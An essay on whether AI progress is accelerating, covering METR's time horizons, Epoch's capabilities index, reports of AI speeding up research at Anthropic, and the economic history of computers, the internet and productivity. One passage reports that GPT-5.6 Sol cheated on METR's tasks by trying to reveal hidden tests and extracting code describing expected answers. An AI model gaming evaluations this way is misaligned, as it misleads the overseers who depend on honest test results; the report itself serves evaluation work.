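General AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no motors or gearboxes to slow their development, and their makers release new ones every few months. If progress has accelerated anywhere, it should show in these models. Two long-running measures show that the pace of progress rose in about 2024 and has been fairly steady since. It may have risen again at Anthropic in late 2025, but the company has kept most of the evidence secret.

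### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It starts by timing people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and gives them tasks that a computer can mark. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, with tools for writing and running code, and METR fits a curve to the results:

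p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Elo formula with a task in place of an opponent. If β is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. METR estimates the trend with a log-linear fit to the horizons of the models that set records.

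A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which models usually finish several times faster. The model has an even chance of success on average across such tasks, but its chances vary widely from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon on the first set of tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know nothing about the project beforehand, so an experienced employee would get more done in two hours.

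### The series from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |
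| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The first five figures come from METR's (2026) update, which enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The last comes from a new, harder set that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats that last figure from the news site The Information.

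METR's doubling times get shorter as the starting date moves later:

| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

This is acceleration in the strict sense, but all three windows include the same recent models, so they aren't three separate confirmations. Part of the difference between the columns comes from the change in tasks. On the larger set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, which makes the increase between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The 89-day figure is therefore less certain than it looks, and 109 days is a reasonable alternative.

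The November update supports the slower figure. According to Faisal, horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days), or growing tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay written after the January update, gave the same tenfold rate and put growth before 2024 at about threefold a year. So growth sped up once, around 2024, and its rate has been roughly constant for the two years since.

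In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and older models' by less (METR, 2026). At the recent pace, 20 per cent is about one month of progress, so the trend hardly changes.

### What the tasks leave out

The estimates are much less certain for long tasks than for short ones. Of the 228 tasks in the set, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over twelve. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which is why Mythos Preview has only a lower limit.

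Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Some of its submissions contained code meant to reveal the hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts (METR, 2026).

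METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and companies can train models on that kind of work. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards the model for attempts that pass a check, so tasks that can't be checked quickly are much harder to train for. The November update therefore included some work that requires judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change and was not surprised by the results.

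These tests count against the idea that horizons measure general ability. They don't show that judgement is improving slowly, because METR would need to repeat them on several generations of models to find a rate. In a January note from METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors wrote that he still believed its core results but that many people overstated their precision.

### Epoch's index and the bend in 2024

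Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, takes its time horizons directly from METR (*METR Time Horizons*), so they are not an independent check on METR's results. Epoch AI also has its own measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single number.

The index works much like an Elo rating, with benchmarks as the opponents. Epoch estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from the scores, so it can compare models that took different tests. Each extra point multiplies a model's ratio of right to wrong answers by a fixed factor that depends on the test. A straight line on the index therefore means that this ratio is growing exponentially, and only an upward bend means acceleration.

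*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch, reported one such bend in April 2024. The best score had grown by about 15 points a year since then, about 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Epoch's later figures, which run to September 2026, show that the faster growth lasted, at 14 points a year since September 2024. The record rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, or about 16 points a year.

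The index and METR's horizons also rise together. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose 24 points while the horizon grew about 60-fold, or about 14 points per tenfold increase in horizon. From GPT-5 to Astra, it rose about 16 points per tenfold increase. At 15 points a year, horizons would be expected to grow roughly tenfold a year, which is what METR finds. This is good support for a single speed-up around 2024 followed by steady growth, though the two measures aren't fully independent because both rely on tests that a computer can mark.

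### The S-curve fitted to METR's data

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. Their S-curve reached half its ceiling on 6 June 2025. On its first set of tasks, METR had measured a time horizon of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve was therefore at about 103 minutes in early June, so its ceiling was about 205 minutes, just under three and a half hours.

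Claude Opus 4.5 was already above the 205-minute ceiling. METR published its horizon of 289 minutes, on the same tasks, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. The confidence interval included 205 minutes, so that result alone didn't settle the question. But Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, three and a half times the ceiling, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, nearly five times as long. Both were measured on the newer tasks, which tend to give recent models longer horizons. The largest such increase METR reported was 55 per cent, and raising the ceiling by that much would bring it to only 5 hours 20 minutes.

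Ge and colleagues got a different answer from METR largely because they fitted the time horizon in minutes, while METR fitted its logarithm. Suppose a curve gives half the true horizon for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in Ge and colleagues' data. The two errors are equal in logarithms, but in minutes the first is under 3 and the second is about 86. A fit that minimises squared errors in minutes therefore gives the second about a thousand times as much weight, so the last few models almost entirely determine the curve. Those models happened to come from a period of slow growth. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, the horizon rose from 94 to 173 minutes, a rate of one doubling every eight months.

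Ge and colleagues also measured the curves' errors in minutes. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because METR had not tried to minimise errors in minutes, and that they tested each curve only on the data used to fit it.

Their more interesting model multiplies two S-curves:

horizon = a · base · (1 + c · reasoning)

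The base curve represents what a model learns from its initial training on large amounts of text. The reasoning curve represents the later training that teaches a model to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview introduced this training in September 2024. The estimated midpoints are November 2024 for the base curve and June 2026 for the reasoning curve. The combined curve stays close to METR's seven-month trend until early July 2026 and then flattens.

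This model has also done badly so far. Extending METR's seven-month doubling trend from GPT-5's 138 minutes on the old tasks gives a little under seven hours in June 2026. Once the reasoning curve passes its midpoint, it can at most double the total, so the ceiling would be around 13 or 14 hours, or somewhat more if the base curve could still grow. Mythos Preview passed that in March, and Astra's time horizon of a working week is about three times as long.

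A weaker form of Ge and colleagues' argument still holds. They didn't claim to have a forecast, only that the data couldn't rule out a plateau, and in late 2025 they were right. Their point that growth depends on new methods continuing to arrive, which Kurzweil and Modis disagreed about, also still holds. METR argues against S-curves partly because time horizons show no sign of slowing. That is true but proves little, because the early part of an S-curve shows no slowing either. METR also argues that small changes in the data produce very different ceilings, and the failure of both of these curves is a good example.

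The essay on tenfold growth makes a similar prediction but gives a more specific cause. The forecast is for horizons to grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets. A company can increase the computing it uses for reinforcement learning very quickly while that share is small, but afterwards only as fast as its total computing grows. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet, but one in 2027 would still fit the prediction.

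### Computing power and money

The computing power used to train the leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, a four- to fivefold increase each year, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. As in chess, steady gains in points accompanied this exponential growth.

Growth in computing power alone can't explain why Epoch's index began rising faster in 2024. Assuming computing power kept growing about 4.5-fold a year, the index rose about 12 points for each tenfold increase in computing power before April 2024 and about 23 points afterwards. The rest of the gain has to come from better methods, and reasoning is the obvious candidate. Epoch dates the change to five months before the reasoning model o1-preview came out, but there are too few record-setting models to date it to the month.

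Spending is growing more slowly than training compute did. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 per cent on the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). At that rate investment doubles every 15 months. To keep increasing training compute 4.5-fold a year while spending grows 1.8-fold, companies would need a further 2.5-fold gain each year from cheaper chips, longer training runs or using a larger share of their machines. Cheaper chips can supply some of that, but the other two have limits. If training compute starts to grow only as fast as budgets and chips allow, and gains per unit of computing stay the same, the index should rise more slowly.

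The companies' revenue, by contrast, has accelerated. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But this could have happened without any company speeding up. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. That acceleration ends once Anthropic dominates the total, and Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep up its pace at that size.

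### Does AI now speed up AI research?

A lasting acceleration would need a cause that gets stronger over time, and the leading candidate is AI. If models help build better models, which then help build even better ones, the growth rate could keep rising. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement.

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was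 confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. Anthropic's own estimate six weeks earlier had been a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts the share at about 80 per cent. On those figures, Anthropic would still have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

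This claim is much stronger than the claim of a bend in 2024, and outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying competitors could learn from the details how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

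The published chart can be read in more than one way, partly because the speed-up depends on models Anthropic hasn't released. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could see a one-off jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fitted well. Growth still speeds up on that reading, but by less. The jump could come from a single step, such as a larger kind of model, that wouldn't recur every year.

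Staff reports are the weakest part of the evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had said a few months earlier about Mythos 5. These were informal polls, and people judge their own productivity badly. Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling for the company. If half of a research project is waiting for experiments, making the other half 12 times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.85, and making it infinitely fast would only double the speed.

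The argument about feedback depends mainly on whether experiments take up a fixed share of the work. If they do, the speed-up stalls, and the trend bends once more and then continues in a straight line. METR found no significant bottleneck likely to take effect within twelve months, but it added that its view had changed several times as it received more information. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the evidence is strong for the first stage. On the second, he argues that a doubling of pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large gain, but does not rule out a shortage limiting gains later. He concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he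 had thought, and that runaway growth afterwards is only moderately more likely.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's own coding agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On four- to eight-hour tasks it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied with the type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

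By METR's formula, these percentages imply a 50 per cent time horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups. That is a doubling every five months, a little slower than on METR's tests, and the October horizon was still far shorter than Astra's, which is a working week. OpenAI's researchers may also have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, in which case the true gain was larger.

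The technology writer Ramez Naam bases his argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* on this gap. At 80 per cent success, he finds that horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio wouldn't affect the growth rate, but Naam says the gap is widening. The calculation above supports this. Extended to 80 per cent success, it gives horizons of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any growth. This estimate is crude because both lengths are well below the shortest tasks in the two groups. On METR's own tests, the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates.

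Naam's evidence is a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of job one can give a model. It is weaker evidence against a speed-up in research, because an agent that fails at most long tasks may still save its user a lot of time. OpenAI's researchers evidently think these agents are useful, since the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day in October at list prices, up 62 per cent in a month. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to reach the "High" level of its scale for AI self-improvement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both judgements concern the level the models have reached and don't measure the rate of progress.

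Outsiders will be able to test the claim about Anthropic when the company releases the models the claim is based on. By dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's recent pace is about 29 points a year, up from about 15. If other companies have sped up as much, and Epoch's scale matches Anthropic's, the record on Epoch's index should reach about 196 by September 2027. At the pace of the past two years, it would reach about 182.

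## What did the spread of computers and the internet look like?

People who want to know how AI will change the economy usually look to information and communication technology (ICT), which includes computers, software, telecommunications and the internet. Its chips improved exponentially for decades, and statisticians recorded how quickly people bought the products and how output changed. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014. Judging by the scale of his chart, this rate is continuously compounded, which means the cost halved about every 16 months.

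### How fast people adopted them

The US Census Bureau has asked households about computers since 1984 and about the internet since 1997.

| | 1984 | 1989 | 1997 | 2000 | 2003 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households with a computer | 8% | 15% | 37% | 51% | 62% | 76% |
| Points gained per year since previous column | | 1.4 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Households with internet access | | | 18% | 42% | 55% | 72% |
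| Points gained per year since previous column | | | | 8.3 | 4.2 | 2.2 |

Computer and internet adoption both followed an S-curve. The share of households with a computer grew almost exponentially from 1984 to 2000, doubling about every six years. Growth began to slow when the share passed half. The yearly gain was largest just before that, between 1997 and 2000.

The dates at which each technology went from 10 to 50 per cent show how much their speeds differed.

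| Technology | 10 per cent | 50 per cent | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home computer | about 1986 | 2000 | 14 |
| Home internet access | about 1996 | 2001 | 5 |
| Mobile phone | 1994 | 2000 | 6 |

The 10 per cent dates for computers and the internet are estimates from the nearest surveys. The mobile phone row uses the industry's count of subscriptions per 100 adults, not households, and it slightly overstates ownership because some people had two subscriptions. Mobile phones levelled off much later than computers and the internet. Pew Research Center surveys found that 62 per cent of American adults had a mobile phone in 2002 and 97 per cent in 2021.

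The internet spread faster than the computer partly because it came later and could use equipment people already had. More than a third of households owned a computer in 1997, and most early internet users connected through their existing phone line.

The early growth of home internet access was a poor guide to its later growth. Between 1997 and 2000, the ratio of connected to unconnected households grew by about half every year, as it would on an S-curve that levels off at 100 per cent. Extending that curve gives 72 per cent of households connected by late 2003. The actual share was 55 per cent, and it took nearly eight more years to reach 72 per cent.

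The price of computing fell much faster than any of these technologies spread. By Nordhaus's figures, a dollar bought roughly 4,000 times as much computation in 2000 as in 1984, while the share of households with a computer rose about sixfold. People who want one computer don't buy proportionally more as the price falls.

### Solow's paradox

Economists usually measure a technology's effect on the economy by labour productivity, or output per hour worked. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. By then, American labour productivity had been growing at less than half its post-war pace for more than a decade.

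The figures below are average annual growth rates from *The zombie robot argument lurches on* by Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens (Economic Policy Institute, 2017).

| Period | Labour productivity | All capital | IT hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 3.3% | 3.9% | 10.6% | |
| 1973–1995 | 1.5% | 3.8% | 12.9% | 16.4% |
| 1995–2002 | 3.3% | 5.1% | 15.6% | 16.3% |
| 2002–2007 | 2.2% | 2.9% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
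| 2007–2016 | 1.3% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 4.2% |

One explanation of the paradox is that firms did not yet have many computers. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, point out that computers reached their long-run share of business equipment, about 5 per cent by value, only in the late 1980s, up from half that ten years earlier. When the share is small, even very fast growth in computer use adds little to output. For instance, if computers account for 1 per cent of national income, a year in which firms use 20 per cent more of them adds about 0.2 per cent to output.

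American labour productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s. By Brynjolfsson and colleagues' figures, productivity grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004, a rate that doubles it in 25 years, but by only 1.3 per cent a year from 2005 to 2016, a rate that takes more than 50 years to double it. Growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other rich countries with comparable data. The 2008 financial crisis was not the main cause, because nearly all of these countries still show a slowdown when the researchers leave out 2008 and 2009.

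Even at its fastest, productivity grew far more slowly than computing. Ten years of 2.8 per cent annual growth raises output per hour by only about 32 per cent. Sceptics and optimists agree that ICT caused most of the speed-up, but disagree about why it took so long to arrive and why it ended.

### The electric motor

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David proposed an explanation for the delay by comparing the computer with the electric motor. Factories began moving to alternating current around 1890, but according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, at least half of American factories still had no electric power in 1919.

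The first factories to switch to electricity mostly wanted cheaper power. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and an owner could replace that engine with one large motor. The bigger gains came when managers gave each machine its own motor. They could then place machines in the order of the work instead of around the shaft, which made efficient assembly lines possible. This change took up to thirty years to spread, and firms that were very good at running the old kind of factory had the most knowledge to discard.

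Computers needed similar changes. In one study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, the productivity benefit of a firm's computer spending was small after one year and kept growing for about seven years. Firms that install large planning systems, which track orders, stock and staff in one place, usually spend several times as much on retraining and reorganisation as on the hardware and software.

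Online shopping shows the same delay across a whole industry. It made up 0.2 per cent of American retail sales in 1999, when many people already expected it to transform shopping, and nearly 10 per cent almost two decades later. Its share therefore doubled about every three and a half years, but for most of that time warehouse stores and supercentres changed retail more.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare productivity growth in the two eras by matching 1915 with 1995. In both, growth was slow for about 25 years, sped up for about a decade (1915 to 1924, and 1995 to 2004), and then slowed again. The electric era had a second wave, with growth of 2.7 per cent a year from 1933 to 1940, so they suggest that AI could bring a second wave too.

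This is a weak basis for a forecast. By their own date matching, the second wave should have begun in 2013, but growth was still slow several years later. The 1933 wave also began at the bottom of the Depression, when output had a lot of room to recover. David's comparison is much better evidence that a large benefit can follow a long delay than that it will arrive on any particular schedule. The delay is also hard to measure, because 1995 was about 35 years after the invention of the integrated circuit but only 24 after the first microprocessor.

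### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that reorganising a firm makes its productivity look worse than it is at first and better than it is later. When a firm buys a machine, statisticians count it as investment, which is part of output. When the firm's own staff spend a year redesigning their work, statisticians count their hours but don't count the redesign as output.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. They get computers, and for two years ten of them stop making goods to write new procedures and train the others. In the third year, five do this. Every ten worker-years of preparation adds three units to each later year's output.

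| Year | Workers preparing | Measured output | True output | Measured growth | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 100 | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | 93 | 103 | +3.3% | +3.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 101 | 106 | +8.6% | +2.9% |
| 4 | 0 | 107.5 | 107.5 | +6.4% | +1.4% |
| 5 | 0 | 107.5 | 107.5 | 0% | 0% |

True output counts each worker's year of preparation as one unit. Measured output dips and then climbs above its starting level, in the shape of a J, while true output rises gently throughout. The boom in measured output ends once the preparation is finished, so a J-curve is a temporary change in growth.

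Brynjolfsson and colleagues state the idea for total factor productivity, the part of growth that measured increases in labour and capital can't explain:

error in measured growth = (r₂K₂/Y) · g(K₂) − (zI₂/Y) · g(I₂)

Here Y is measured output, K₂ is the stock of uncounted capital, I₂ is new investment in it, r₂ and z are their respective prices, and g is a growth rate. When firms rapidly increase this investment, the second term is larger and measured growth is too low. Later, when the stock is large and investment has levelled off, measured growth is too high. With the illustrative numbers in the paper's appendix, measured growth is about 0.6 points too low for two years, about right in the third, and up to 0.3 points too high after that.

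The theory is sound, but it probably explains only a small part of the slowdown after 2004. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the example of the $80 billion that firms spent on driverless cars from 2014 to 2017 with almost nothing to sell. They calculate that this spending could have lowered measured productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, compared with a total slowdown of 1.5 points a year.

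The slowdown also lasted too long for uncounted investment to explain it. A steady amount of uncounted investment lowers the level of measured productivity once and has no further effect on its growth. To lower measured growth by 1.5 percentage points every year from 2005 to 2016, uncounted investment would have had to rise by about 16 per cent of output, ignoring any returns on it. That is roughly as much as Americans spend on all new private buildings, equipment and software.

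### Was the boom all there was?

Robert Gordon, who ranks the computer below indoor plumbing and electrification, thinks the gains from ICT are mostly over. In his view, productivity growth has been declining for a long time, with a one-off exception from 1995 to 2004, and slow growth is now normal.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that slow productivity growth in one decade is almost no help in predicting growth in the next. In American data since 1948, labour productivity growth over ten years explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in growth over the following ten. Forecasters who extrapolated from past growth would have missed the slowdown after the early 1970s and the boom after the early 1990s.

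This is a good argument against Gordon's forecast, though the data cover only about seven separate decades, too few to detect a moderate link between past and future growth. It doesn't count against his reading of the past, because if fast growth doesn't predict more fast growth, the boom of 1995 to 2004 is no evidence that ICT put the economy on a permanently faster path.

Mishel and Bivens use the same record to argue against the claim that automation is accelerating. They argue that if robots and software were replacing workers ever faster, firms would be buying more equipment and software, and output per hour would be rising faster. Their data show the opposite. From 1995 to 2002, hardware grew fast enough to double in under five years, but at its 2007 to 2016 growth rate, doubling would take almost fifteen. Software growth slowed about as sharply.

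The Economic Policy Institute report also measures how much employment moves between occupations, as it should when machines take over some kinds of work. In each decade from 1940 to 1980, 12 to 13 per cent of jobs shifted from shrinking occupations to growing ones, compared with only 6 per cent in the 2000s. Some of the earlier movement came from people leaving farms, but the report finds a large drop even without farm jobs.

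Mishel and Bivens make a similar point about robots. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that industrial robots eliminated between 360,000 and 670,000 US jobs from 1990 to 2007. The upper figure is about 40,000 a year, and the same study attributed three times as many losses to trade with China. Mishel and Bivens doubt even these estimates, because the study measured job losses in individual areas and relied on strong assumptions to calculate a national total.

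For the years they cover, Mishel and Bivens make the stronger case. Brynjolfsson and McAfee dated the inflection point to roughly 2006 to 2011, but neither investment nor productivity had sped up by 2016. However, a firm can automate more on the same equipment budget if its software improves. Investment has also picked up since then, at least among the largest technology firms, as their plans for 2026 show. By Mishel and Bivens's test, this is a sign of acceleration, although most of the spending is on data centres and does not show how much work the firms' customers have automated.

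Another reply to the sceptics is that the statistics leave out most of the benefit. Hal Varian, then chief economist at Google, said in 2015 that people underrated Silicon Valley because nobody had a good way to measure what it produced. Free maps, search and video add little to measured output, however much people use them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reject this explanation as the main cause of the slowdown. They cite four studies that used different methods and data and all reached that conclusion. Statisticians also missed many of the benefits of earlier inventions, so the error could create a false slowdown only if it had grown a lot after 2004. And uncounted tools still raise the measured output of the firms that use them. If a free map lets a courier deliver more parcels in a day, the extra deliveries are counted.

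### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The strongest version of the inflection-point claim is that computing will eventually make the whole economy grow faster and faster. Economists call this an economic singularity, which Nordhaus defines as growth above 20 per cent a year. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited*, Kurzweil's forecasts implied that the American economy would grow by at least 3.5 per cent a year from about 2002. Between then and 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004 and in 2021, when the economy was rebounding from the pandemic.

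Nordhaus explains why cheap computing need not speed up the economy. People can't eat what their phones produce, and making almost anything takes materials, energy and labour as well as information. In a simplified form of his model,

growth of output = α · (growth of information capital) + (1 − α) · (growth of labour)

where information capital means computers and software, adjusted for how much better they have become, and α is their share of national income. If information capital grows by 20 per cent a year and labour by 1 per cent, output grows by about 2 per cent when α is 5 per cent, and by 10.5 per cent when α is 50 per cent.

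The outcome depends on whether α, computing's share of spending, rises. When computing gets 10 per cent cheaper relative to labour, firms use more of it. If they increase its use relative to labour by more than 10 per cent, its share of spending grows. If they increase it by less, its share shrinks, and further improvements in computers matter less and less. Economists call the percentage change in relative use divided by the percentage change in relative price the elasticity of substitution, so computing's share grows when the elasticity is above one and shrinks when it is below one.

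In one of Nordhaus's simulations, technology improves by a steady 10 per cent a year, the number of workers stays constant and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of his chart, but only after about 70 years. Steady exponential progress in a technology can therefore make output growth accelerate, and a few decades without acceleration don't rule it out later. For this reason Nordhaus also tested American data for earlier signs.

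| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous | Estimates were close to one |
| Productivity growth rising | Negative | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 per cent a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive | Up by almost half a point a year since 2000 |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
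| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Positive | Up overall, but computers' own share had recently fallen |
| Hidden productivity gains appearing outside the ICT industries | Negative | No broad speed-up |

Only two of the six tests were positive, both weakly. Nordhaus extended those two trends and found that capital's share of income would reach his model's takeoff level around 2100, and that information capital would take more than a century.

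His evidence that no singularity was under way by 2014 is strong, but his dates are much weaker because he extended each trend at its past rate, which assumes no acceleration. One participant in an online discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, also objected that he used a fairly small amount of short-term data.

The tests are still useful because researchers can repeat them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows the same six indicators and has set rules for scoring each one. The lab warns that even positive readings on all six would be consistent with explosive growth but would not prove that it was coming.

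### A harvest in 2025?

Brynjolfsson now believes the rising part of the J-curve has begun. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026), he says that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that the economy is moving into a "harvest phase". Stephen Brown of the forecasting firm Capital Economics, quoted in the same Fortune article, noted that output in the ICT industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 while their employment fell, and concluded that AI was contributing a lot.

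*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, disputes this. Labour productivity, or output per hour, grew by about 2.5 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Total factor productivity grew by only 0.07 per cent after adjusting for firms working their staff and equipment harder. Nearly all the gain in output per hour therefore came from sources such as more capital and busier workplaces, leaving almost none to attribute to new technology.

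This is a particular problem for the harvest claim. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' model, the harvest is the stage at which uncounted capital starts to produce returns and measured growth in total factor productivity overstates true growth. A figure near zero fits the earlier stage better, when firms are still investing in AI and have yet to see most of the return. These estimates are also too noisy for a single year to settle the question. Even the 2.5 per cent was below the average from 1995 to 2004, which ICT helped to sustain.

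## Is AI spreading faster than computers and the internet did?

AI has spread faster than computers and the internet did, measured by the number of people who use it. In spring 2026, three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 62 per cent of working-age Americans used generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. The internet took about seven years to reach 60 per cent. AI's lead is smaller at work, and it may disappear if one counts hours of use instead.

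### Surveys of people

For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024. To compare AI with computers, they copied a question from the government's monthly labour survey, which asked workers in 1984 whether they directly used a computer for their job. They explained what generative AI is, named a few products and asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They counted the quarter of respondents who had never heard of it as non-users.

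They found that 27 per cent of employed people used generative AI for their jobs two years after ChatGPT came out. In 1984, three years after IBM's first personal computer, 25 per cent used a computer for their jobs. The gap was much wider outside work, at 34 per cent for AI and 5 per cent for computers. Graduates were about twice as likely as other workers to use either technology.

Bick and colleagues ran their survey online, so it might have attracted people who like new technology. The Pew Research Center, which recruits by post and includes people without internet access, found that 27 per cent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024. Bick and colleagues found 29 per cent at least six months later, so their figure doesn't look too high.

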